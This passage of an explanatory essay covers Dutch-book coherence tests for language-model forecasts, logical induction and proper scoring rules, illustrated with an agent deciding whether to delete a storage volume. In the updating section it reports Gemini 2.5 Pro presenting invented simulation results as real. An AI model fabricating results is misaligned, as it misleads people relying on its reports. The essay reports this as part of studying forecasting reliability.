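The theorem states that some choice of $b_i$ makes this profit positive in every outcome if and only if no probability distribution over the outcomes gives each event the probability $p_i$.

Suppose a distribution does give those probabilities. Then each ticket's average payout, weighted by the distribution, equals its price, so each bet has an average profit of zero. So does the whole set of bets, and a quantity that averages zero can't be positive in every outcome. A coherent agent is therefore safe from Dutch books.

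Now suppose no distribution gives those probabilities. For the deletion, we can plot the credence in "wrong" along one axis and the credence in "fine" along the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line between the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent's pair, (0.02, 0.90), lies below that line because it sums to 0.92 instead of 1. A trader who buys one of each ticket therefore pays 0.92 and collects 1 whichever outcome occurs. With more events, the line becomes a solid with the possible outcomes at its corners. If the agent's credences lie outside the solid, a flat surface separates them from it, and the direction perpendicular to that surface, towards the solid, gives the number of each ticket to buy or sell.

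The trader needs to know nothing about deletions, only how the events are logically related.

### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's stock price

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) acted as a trader betting against 15 models. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more, measured in standard deviations of those 60 returns. The four bins give 14 events, counting every combination except the impossible one and the certain one. The model gave the probability of each event in a separate session, without seeing its other answers, as happens when different users ask related questions.

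The study covered 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) and 365,100 answers. All but 19,600 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model released before those dates, so the findings about prompts rest on that one model.

For each set of answers, the trader may stake at most one unit in total and looks for the largest profit that it can guarantee:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

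This is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. Without the limit on stakes, the trader could make any sure profit arbitrarily large.

In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last range consists of the other two, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each part for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. If the return lands in either part, the trader collects a third and pays out a third. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. In both cases the trader keeps 0.01113 per unit staked.

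The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. The parts fall short of the whole by 0.0334. Raising both parts by 0.01113 and lowering the whole by 0.01113 closes the gap, and no set of smaller changes can, because three changes have to cover 0.0334 between them. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two quantities always agree:

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\; \max_i \Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\,\pi_j - p_i\Big|,$$

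where $\pi$ ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes.

This makes the profit a lower bound on the model's error. If tomorrow's return has true probabilities, they are coherent, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong by at least 1.1 percentage points. We can know this before the market opens. However, the calculation doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it puts no upper limit on the error.

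GPT-OSS-120B lost an average of 0.002067 per unit staked. It lost at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding explains at most 0.00005 of the average loss, since the model reported its probabilities to four decimal places. Even so, it was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of much newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost an average of 0.1994, so the worst of its 14 probabilities for each stock-day was off by at least about 20 percentage points on average.

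The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Coherence also separated the models more sharply. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in the trader's profit and only 32 in Brier score.

The narrow range of Brier scores probably reflects the difficulty of predicting stocks more than the abilities of the language models. An agent that ignored the data and gave each bin 25% would be coherent and would score exactly 3/14, or 0.214, whatever the stock did. One that gave the bins the shares of a bell curve (roughly 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%) would average about 0.205 if returns followed that curve. Even a good forecaster can't do much better, because next-day returns are so hard to predict. Accuracy might vary far more in a field where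 some models have relevant information that others lack.

### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks on the same day, first separately and then jointly ("A falls in this bin and B in that one"). Adding the joint questions raised the trader's average profit by 0.00244, more than the entire loss in the basic test. Part of such an increase is automatic, because a trader with more bets to choose from can never do worse. So they also compared sets of eight questions in which only the connections differed. In a linked set, the joint questions covered all four possibilities for stock B alongside one bin for stock A, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that bin. The model lost 0.00097 more on linked sets than on unlinked ones when the questions covered two stocks, and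 0.0021 more when they covered two days.

Adding context irrelevant to the stock greatly increased the models' incoherence, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The experimenters added one remark in which the user said, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. The gut feeling and a remark about feeling optimistic increased incoherence the most, but even the coffee remark had a measurable effect.

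A small bias could produce losses of this size. Suppose a model would give 40% to an event and 60% to its complement, but a mention of 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, and the trader earns 0.02 per unit staked, about ten times the basic loss. If an optimistic user knows something about the stock, that is a reason to raise the probability of a gain and lower the probability of a loss by the same amount.

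Useful information didn't reliably help either. Giving the model counts of the past returns in each bin reduced incoherence, but telling it to count them itself, or adding the company's name or a news headline, increased incoherence. Averaging five answers to the same question changed little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, so GPT-OSS-120B can evidently make its answers consistent when it gives them together. But an agent usually faces one decision at a time, surrounded by a lot of irrelevant text.

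### Selected checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested models on ordinary forecasting questions. They wrote ten rules and checked each on its own small group of questions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, a paraphrased question must get the same answer, and $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ must equal $P(A \text{ and } B)$. A model can pass all ten checks and still be incoherent in a way no rule covers, whereas the linear program finds every violation within a fixed set of events.

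Their trader also deals on different terms. It bets against a market whose prices respond to trades logarithmically, so errors near 0 and 1 cost more. For an event and its negation, the sure profit is

$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big),$$

where *p* and *q* are the two stated probabilities. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.010, while 89% and 1% give about 0.057. The linear program scores both pairs at 0.05, since both sums miss 1 by a tenth. The logarithmic measure seems better suited to rare disasters, where a slip from 2% to 1% halves the estimated risk.

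By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting sites. A failure meant an inconsistency at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. Paleka and colleagues then compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores. Consistency with the rule for conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Consistency with the negation rule was a much less dependable predictor, with correlations of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

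Averaged over all ten rules, the profit measure correlated with accuracy at 0.62 and 0.49. Error rates on the academic test MMLU correlated with it at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link between consistency and accuracy may therefore come from some models being better overall.

If that is right, making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. An experiment by Paleka and colleagues fits this. They built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini a question together with a related one, then replaces the answers with the consistent ones a trader would bet on. For example, if GPT-4o-mini gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, the forecaster changes these to about 45% and 55%. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for these corrections, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

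### Bets made before and after the evidence

All the bets so far take place at one time, so they don't test how an agent learns. David Lewis devised a Dutch book with bets placed at different times, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It supports *conditionalisation*, the rule that an agent's credence in a claim after learning some evidence should equal its earlier credence in the claim given that evidence.

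Suppose an agent has a credence of 20% that the log will show recent activity on the storage volume, and of 10% that the log will show activity and the live system uses the volume. Its conditional credence that the live system uses the volume, given activity, is 10/20, or 50%. Its fair price is therefore 50 cents for a conditional ticket that pays $1 if the log shows activity and the live system uses the volume, and is refunded if the log shows no activity. At that price, the ticket gives a 10% chance of $1, worth 10 cents, and an 80% chance of a 50-cent refund, worth 40 cents, for a total of 50 cents.

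Now suppose the agent overreacts and always moves to 60% when it sees activity. A trader who knows this can make the three bets below. The amounts come from a worked example in Talbott's (2008) *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, and the entries are the agent's gains in cents.

| | No activity | Activity, live | Activity, not live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: agent pays 2 for a ticket worth 10 if there is activity | −2 | +8 | +8 |
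| Before: agent sells the conditional ticket for 50 | 0 | −50 | +50 |
| After activity: agent buys a $1 ticket on "live" for 60 | 0 | +40 | −60 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The agent sells at 50 cents and buys back at 60, so it loses 10 cents whenever there is activity. The small bet in the first row spreads that loss over every outcome. If the agent underreacted, the trader would reverse all three bets.

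The trader has to know in advance how the agent will react, so this particular book doesn't work against an agent with no fixed rule, though lacking a rule is hardly an advantage. According to the PhilArchive abstract of J. Dmitri Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), the theorems behind such arguments also need non-trivial assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire. In a novel situation, the log may contain evidence the agent had never considered. The agent would then have had no conditional price for that evidence, so the trader would have nothing to buy back.

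*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how well language models update. The researchers first tested three models for coherence, using 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model violated almost every coherence rule in more than half of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, but 80% to it controlling at least 75%. When they asked a set's questions together in a single chat, Gemini's violations fell to 10% of the sets, and those of Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B fell to one set in 30.

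The test counts even tiny discrepancies, and one of its paraphrases is doubtful because a court can block a rule without striking it down. The Donbass answers are still a clear error.

To test updating, Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes with made-up names, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They gave the models the prior probabilities and the distribution of each measurement. In one example with four equally likely classes, the measurement was about 29 times as likely under one class as under another and practically impossible under the other two. Bayes' rule gives the most likely class a probability of 29/30, or 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B gave it 64.3% when it had to answer immediately and exactly 96.7% when it could reason first.

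Another test had models play Twenty Questions with animals, and compared each model's credences with those that Bayes' rule implies from its own probabilities for each answer. With reasoning, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The procedure also added new animals to the list after every round, which Bayes' rule doesn't cover.

A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one, so it reported invented results and gave 85% to a class whose correct probability was 26%. When the experimenters told it not to simulate, it assigned 0% to two classes whose correct probabilities were 16% and 26%, an error that no later measurement could have corrected. Once it could run Python code, all four of its probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of the correct values.

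So current models can do the arithmetic of updating if they have time to reason and the right tools. But the experimenters supplied the priors and distributions, which an agent in a novel situation has to find for itself.

### Training against a trader

A computer can calculate the trader's profit without knowing any outcomes, so developers could also use that profit in training. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes adding the model's sure loss as a penalty alongside other training signals. He expects that a second model could search for the questions on which the first is most exploitable. Earlier work he reviews suggests that training can improve coherence. For example, Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for forecasting outcomes correctly, and its violations of the consistency checks still fell.

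In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that ordinary training produces models from which a trader can make a guaranteed profit. Suppose half the writers in a body of text assert a claim and half deny it, and that 60% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 40% of those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 60% in a formal context and 40% in an informal one. A trader can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents in the informal context, sell an identical one for 60 cents in the formal context, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Training on more text from the same writers wouldn't close the gap, because the model is already right about the text. Style is evidence of who is writing, but a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim.

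Dragonevskiy then trained small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) against such a trader. In the first experiment, four training runs combined factual questions with a penalty for the trader's profit. Incoherence between statements and their negations almost vanished, but two of the runs achieved coherence by sacrificing accuracy. Models could do this either by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

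In the next experiment he added a Brier score on statements already known to be true or false. The table shows the trader's profit per unit staked for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the median for negations and the mean for formats.

| Training | Statement and its negation | Same question in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
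| Facts, Brier score and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The trader seems to have been essential for consistency between formats, since the Brier score alone did not improve it. Accuracy on new factual questions was no worse with the trader (84.8%) than without it (83.2%). Eight of the ten runs were stable, but at 7 billion parameters one run in four collapsed under the same settings.

This is early evidence. Dragonevskiy worked alone and without peer review, and the test questions came largely from the same templates as the training questions. Paleka and colleagues' forecaster improved only on the rules it had used, which is a reason to expect less improvement on unfamiliar kinds of question.

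### Does an agent have to care about the trader?

Incoherence can harm an agent even if no trader exists or the agent declines to bet, because the wording of a question can determine whether a company keeps its data. Suppose an agent has credences of 2% in "wrong" and 90% in "fine", and the threshold is 5%, as in the opening example. If its software uses the agent's stated chance of an error, the agent deletes the volume. If the software instead subtracts the chance of success from 100%, it gets a 10% chance of error, and the agent stops to ask a human.

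David Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) gives a more general reply. Believing a claim while disbelieving "this claim or that one" is a failure of logic, whether or not anyone profits from it. Christensen suggests that being more confident of a claim than of "this claim or that one" is much the same kind of failure. Gemini's Donbass answers have this form, because controlling at least 75% of a region is one way of controlling at least 70% of it. On this view, the Dutch book only reveals an inconsistency. A separate argument, based on accuracy, derives the probability axioms without any betting.

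The assumption that the values of bets add up is harder to justify. A Dutch book works only if an agent willing to take each of several bets is also willing to take them all. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that having one bet can change what another is worth, so an agent might offer prices of 2 cents and 90 cents for two tickets separately but refuse to trade both together. Small stakes rule out cases where the agent is short of money or averse to risk, but they don't fully answer Schick, because assuming that the values of bets add up comes close to assuming that probabilities do.

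This problem affects Andrews and Sarkar's measure less than it affects the original argument, because a reader who rejects the bets can still interpret 0.01113 as the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. But that reader needs another reason to want coherence, such as Christensen's or the lost data.

The betting definition also requires one price for both buying and selling. An agent with no record to go on might reasonably buy a ticket only below 2 cents and sell it only above 20 cents. Theories with separate buying and selling prices allow this.

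Another objection, which applies especially to language models, is that a stated confidence may be only text, so a trader who exploits it may show nothing about what the model believes. Andrews and Sarkar accept that coherence is a property of a model's responses. Andrews cites an experiment by Yamin and colleagues (2026) in which models' stated probabilities did not fully account for their choices. A model could therefore pass every test in this section and act on quite different probabilities. As a possible remedy, Andrews describes having a model divide money among assets that pay off in different circumstances, then checking whether any single set of probabilities and utilities explains its choices. He found no published test of this kind on language models.

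The objection matters much less for an agent whose software compares the stated number with a threshold, because that number then determines what the agent does, whatever the model believes.

### Coherence without outcomes

A dogmatist is also coherent. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No trader can guarantee a profit against this forecaster, although anyone who bets the other way will almost certainly make one. Dragonevskiy found a milder case in practice with an untrained model of 7 billion parameters. It looked almost perfectly coherent on his main measure, partly because it answered nearly everything with a probability close to 0 or 1, which makes many consistency checks easy to pass.

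A richer set of questions catches some uninformative answers, but not all. An agent that says 50% to everything passes any test that uses only negations and paraphrases. On the 14 stock events it would lose 0.25 per unit staked, more than any of the 15 models, because four separate bins can't each have a probability of 50%. But an agent that says 25% for each bin and adds these correctly for combinations of bins would lose nothing, despite having learned nothing from the stock's history.

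Coherence checks are most attractive for forecasts that nobody can score yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, over three times the figure for the next day. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve in 2028. In both cases, a high profit proves that some of the answers are wrong. A low profit is weaker evidence that they are right, because it relies on the correlation between coherence and accuracy, which researchers have measured only on questions with known answers. Deciding whether that correlation holds for unprecedented events is another reference class problem. Paleka and colleagues also warn that training models directly for low profits could weaken the correlation.

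The agent that reached its 2% by adding the risks of a wrong volume and a faulty script is coherent if it is certain that nothing else can go wrong. If it says 18% when asked for the probability of some other failure, a trader can exploit the inconsistency immediately. Lowering the 18% to zero would restore coherence just as well as raising the 2% to 20%.

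## Prices for unproved mathematical statements: the logical inductor

The 14 stock events had simple logical connections, and a computer could list every possible outcome. Mathematical claims are harder. For example, nobody has calculated pi as far as digit number 10<sup>100</sup>, and a credence of about 10% that this digit is a 7 seems right, because the known digits are all about equally common. But the axioms of arithmetic already determine the digit. A coherent agent has to give the claim 100% if the digit is a 7, because the claim then follows from the axioms just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, and 0% if it isn't. So 10% is incoherent either way, and a trader who knew the digit could profit from it without risk.

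Philosophers and computer scientists call this *logical uncertainty*. The agent has all the information it needs and lacks only the time to work out what follows from it. Agents also face this outside mathematics. For example, an agent that can read a company's entire configuration may have everything it needs to work out whether the live system uses a storage volume, but may have to act before it has traced every connection.

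More computing power can't fully solve the problem, because no program can give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every claim that the axioms refute. Ian Hacking discussed one repair in 1967, which is to require coherence only for logical connections that someone has already proved. This weaker requirement allows a probability of 10% for the digit, but it also allows 90%.

### A market with a slow theorem prover

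*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposed a weaker version of the Dutch book test that a program can pass. The test considers only traders with limited computing time, and the reasoner fails only if one of them can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount.

Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly releases theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have released everything provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic in at most *n* characters. A *plausible world* on day *n* assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far.

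A trader is a program that turns the prices up to today into a list of shares to buy and sell. Suppose it buys $t_i(\varphi)$ shares of sentence $\varphi$ on day *i* at the price $P_i(\varphi)$, with negative numbers for sales. In world *W*, where $W(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if not, its total gain by day *n* is

$$G_n(W) = \sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\varphi} t_i(\varphi)\,\big[W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\big].$$

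The trader *exploits* the reasoner if, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, these gains have a lower bound but no upper bound. The **logical induction criterion** requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to compute the trades for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*². A reasoner that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

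For example, suppose that each day brings a new sentence saying that some distant digit of pi is even. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the positions using the Ackermann function, which outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials, because a program can calculate the *n*th digit in polynomial time and could keep up with consecutive digits. Suppose also that the reasoner prices every unsettled sentence at 0.30, although half of them are true. A trader buys one share for 30 cents, waits for the prover to settle that sentence, then buys another. It gains 70 cents if the sentence is true and loses 30 cents if it is false. After 100 settled purchases, 50 of them true, it has gained 50 × 0.70 − 50 × 0.30, or 20 dollars. As long as the proportion of true sentences stays close to half in the long run, the gains grow without limit and the worst loss along the way is finite, so the trader exploits the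 reasoner.

The waiting is essential because it limits the trader's possible loss. A trader that bought a share every day might hold 1,000 unsettled shares, and it would lose 300 dollars in a plausible world where all of them are worthless. That possible loss would keep growing as the trader bought more. The waits may be extremely long, but the criterion has no deadline.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one in four steps.

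1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day *n* it runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid list of trades in that time, those are its trades for the day, and otherwise it makes none. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list, along with a great many useless ones.

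2. **Cap their losses.** The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It shrinks any trade that could take a copy over its budget in some plausible world. Suppose the digit trader's first three purchases all fail, which costs 90 cents. The copy with a budget of 1 dollar can then buy only a third of a share for its remaining 10 cents. The original trader would have bought a whole share and could now be down 1.20, so the algorithm stops this copy for good. A trader that exploits the reasoner has limited losses, so at least one of its copies has a large enough budget never to be affected.

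3. **Combine their trades.** The algorithm adds all the copies together into one large trader, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2<sup>−(*k*+*b*)</sup>. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so the algorithm only has to run finitely many programs on any day. The weighted budgets add up to 2 dollars, which is the most that the combined trader can ever lose. If any single trader could exploit the reasoner, the combined trader could too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains.

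4. **Set prices at which the combined trader can't gain.** This is difficult because the trades depend on today's prices, which the algorithm has to choose by looking at the trades. Some trading rules would make the problem impossible. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. No price would stop this trader from trading profitably. The definition therefore allows only traders whose orders change continuously with the price.

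To see how step 4 works, suppose that the digit trader buys 5 × (0.5 − *p*) shares at price *p*. It buys one share at 0.30, none at 0.50, and sells at anything higher. Now define an adjustment that adds the number of shares ordered to the price, and cuts the result off at 0 or 1:

$$p \mapsto \max\big(0, \min(1,\; p + t(p))\big).$$

The adjustment leaves the price unchanged only at 0.50, where the trader orders nothing. With many sentences, the prices form a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence, and the adjustment maps this cube continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the adjustment leaves at least one point unchanged. If the combined trader is buying a sentence at that point, the sentence's price must be 1, and the trader can't gain by paying a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar. If the trader is selling, the price must be 0, so the trader can't gain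 by selling either.

The exact prices may not be rational numbers, so the algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to keep the combined trader's gain on day *n* to at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars in every world. Its total gain therefore stays below a dollar, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the prices.

The budgets also make the prices more accurate over time. If a second trader with the same weight buys 5 × (0.3 − *p*) shares of each digit sentence, the two orders cancel at a price of 0.40. The second trader is then selling shares for 40 cents when they are worth 50 cents on average, so its copies gradually run out of money and the price moves towards 0.50.

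### What a logical inductor learns

Each of the following results has much the same proof: if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices are also coherent. The limiting price is 1 for a theorem and 0 for a sentence that can be disproved from the axioms, and the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B if they can't both be true.

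It is easy to get theorems right eventually. A program could price everything at 0 and change each sentence to 1 when its proof arrived. The more impressive result is that a logical inductor **learns patterns ahead of proof**. Suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that no general proof of this exists. For each input, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program for long enough proves it. If $\varphi_n$ is the sentence for input *n*, then

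$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1,$$

even if the proof of $\varphi_n$ arrives vastly later than day *n*. The condition is that an efficient program can write out the sequence of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

The prices also come to reflect logical connections between statements before anyone knows the answers. In this example, when *n* is large, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input *n* add up to about 1 by day *n*. The language models in the previous section often gave probabilities that didn't add up correctly, even in much easier cases.

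If there is no useful pattern, a logical inductor learns the frequency instead. Its price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% on the Ackermann digits of pi, provided that no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out a subsequence where 7s are more or less common. Nobody has proved that these digits satisfy this condition, though it is natural to guess that they do.

**Calibration** also has conditions. Among the sentences in a sequence that are priced near 80% on their own day, the proportion that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges at all. This assumes that the sequence is efficient to write down, that the axioms settle every sentence in it, and that infinitely many of the sentences are priced near 80%. If the proportion doesn't converge, even reasonable prices can look badly calibrated. Suppose that sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000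 and so on, and that one unpredictable digit makes all the sentences in a group true or all of them false. A price of 50% is reasonable for each sentence. But a group of 1,000 follows only 111 earlier sentences, so at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true after a true group, and at most 10% are after a false one. Methods that randomise their forecasts can guarantee calibration on any sequence. A logical inductor is calibrated, in the sense that its average error tends to zero, if an efficient program can find out whether each sentence is true before the inductor has to price the next.

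The last main result is **trust in future beliefs**. For an efficient sequence of sentences and a suitable schedule of later days *f*(*n*), the price on day *n* approaches the price that the reasoner expects to publish on day *f*(*n*). If it expects to become more confident later, it becomes more confident now. Roughly, its probability for a claim, conditional on later giving that claim more than 95%, is at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp cutoff because some sentences are about the prices themselves. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80%, the price on that day settles so close to 80% that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

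The criterion also rules out a kind of dogmatism that can survive a Dutch book test. The forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% faces no guaranteed loss. But if a reasoner's price for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute keeps falling towards zero, a trader can spend 50 cents on the first share, 25 cents on the next, and so on. The trader never spends more than a dollar in total, and in a plausible world where the sentence is true, the value of its shares grows without limit. The limiting price of such a sentence must therefore be strictly between 0 and 1. Similarly, the limiting prices give every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the weight it has in Solomonoff's prior, so a logical inductor can also learn from data about the physical world.

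### One new sentence

These theorems partly answer the reference class problem. The sentence "this program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to many sequences, such as sentences saying that the program outputs 17 on other inputs, or that it gives other outputs on input 32. A logical inductor's prices eventually reflect every efficiently describable pattern in all of these sequences at once, so there is no need to choose one.

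However, an agent usually needs a price for one sentence today, and the criterion puts no limit on how wrong that price can be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can change all the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. For example, if we set every price on day 23 to zero, an agent that used that day's prices would give 0% to both "this script will finish" and "this script won't finish". The criterion permits this because no trader can make unlimited gains from one bad day.

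The specific algorithm behaves better than that, but its guarantee is still extremely weak. The limits in the construction imply that a trader at position *k* on the list, with a budget of *b* dollars, can gain at most about 3 × 2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> dollars after it joins. If the digit trader were number 100 and had a budget of 10 dollars, the limit would be about 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> dollars. At a gain of 20 cents per purchase, the proof allows about 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> badly priced digits before the reasoner has to learn. The reasoner may learn much sooner, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

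A cleverer design can't provide a general deadline either. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence and any level below 100%, such as 99%, a day after which the sentence's price would have to stay above that level if it were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price that is not above the required level after the deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search will eventually succeed. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 100%, so the second search will eventually succeed. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so we can't calculate such deadlines for every sentence.

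The running time is also enormous. To cap a trader's losses, the algorithm checks every combination of truth values that the known theorems allow, and 100 logically independent sentences have about 10<sup>30</sup> such combinations. It then searches for prices by trying one list of prices after another. Restricting the traders to faster programs would reduce the work, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition. But a reasoner that only has to withstand weaker traders may miss patterns that stronger ones would find. The algorithm also can't concentrate on the sentence an agent needs for its next decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

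Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can combine three desirable properties: approaching certainty in every true general rule as it sees the rule hold in more and more cases, avoiding dogmatism, and being at least weakly coherent in the limit. A logical inductor becomes confident that the axioms of arithmetic produce no contradiction within any particular length of proof that we can compute, but it never becomes certain that they produce none at all.

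Someone might also object that a trader may never collect its profit. Suppose a trader pays 5 dollars for ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, and the prover then releases "A or B". The holdings are now worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, but if the axioms settle neither A nor B, no share ever pays out. As with the ordinary Dutch book, the best reply is probably that the bets reveal a fault in the prices, because 20% and 30% are too low for two claims of which at least one is true. That reply doesn't help with the missing deadline, which seems to me the more serious problem for an agent.

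### From prices to decisions

The original algorithm only prices sentences, but later researchers have applied the same idea to choosing actions. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) discusses logical induction alongside the *boundedly rational inductive agent*, a design in which the highest-bidding trader handles each decision problem. The paper interprets the main results for both designs as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the economic theory that market prices leave traders no reliable way to make a profit.

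Another application is predicting other programs. Suppose two programs can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. With a limited budget for proofs, it treats an opponent it has almost finished analysing the same as one it knows nothing about. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests treating "the opponent cooperates" as a sentence with a price, so that an agent can update its confidence while it searches for a proof. The agent can then act on that price before it finds one. But if it meets the opponent only once, it needs the price of a single sentence on a single day, and the criterion allows that price to be anything from 0 to 1.

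## Paying language models for accurate confidence: scoring rules as training rewards

In a logical inductor, prices improve because traders that predict badly run out of money. Developers can put similar pressure on a language model by rewarding accurate stated confidence during training. They need questions with known answers and a reward that the model can't increase by misstating its confidence.

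### Why an honest number gets the best score

Suppose an agent has a credence of *q* in a claim and states a probability of *p*. Its Brier penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the claim is true and *p*² if it is false, so it expects a penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The agent can change only its stated probability *p*, not its credence *q*. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected penalty is smallest at *p* = *q*. A score is a *proper scoring rule* if an agent expects its best result when it reports its actual credence. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, an agent with a credence of 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

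The *logarithmic score* is also proper. If an agent gives a claim probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. Suppose a deletion fails after an agent gave failure a probability of 2%. The Brier penalty is 0.96, and it would have been just under 1 if the agent had said 0.1%. The logarithmic penalties for those two forecasts are 3.9 and 6.9, and the penalty for saying 0% is infinite. Saying 1% when the chance is 2% raises the expected Brier penalty by as much as saying 51% when the chance is 50%, but it raises the expected logarithmic penalty by about 20 times as much. This is another reason to prefer the logarithmic score for rare disasters, though its unlimited penalty causes problems in training.

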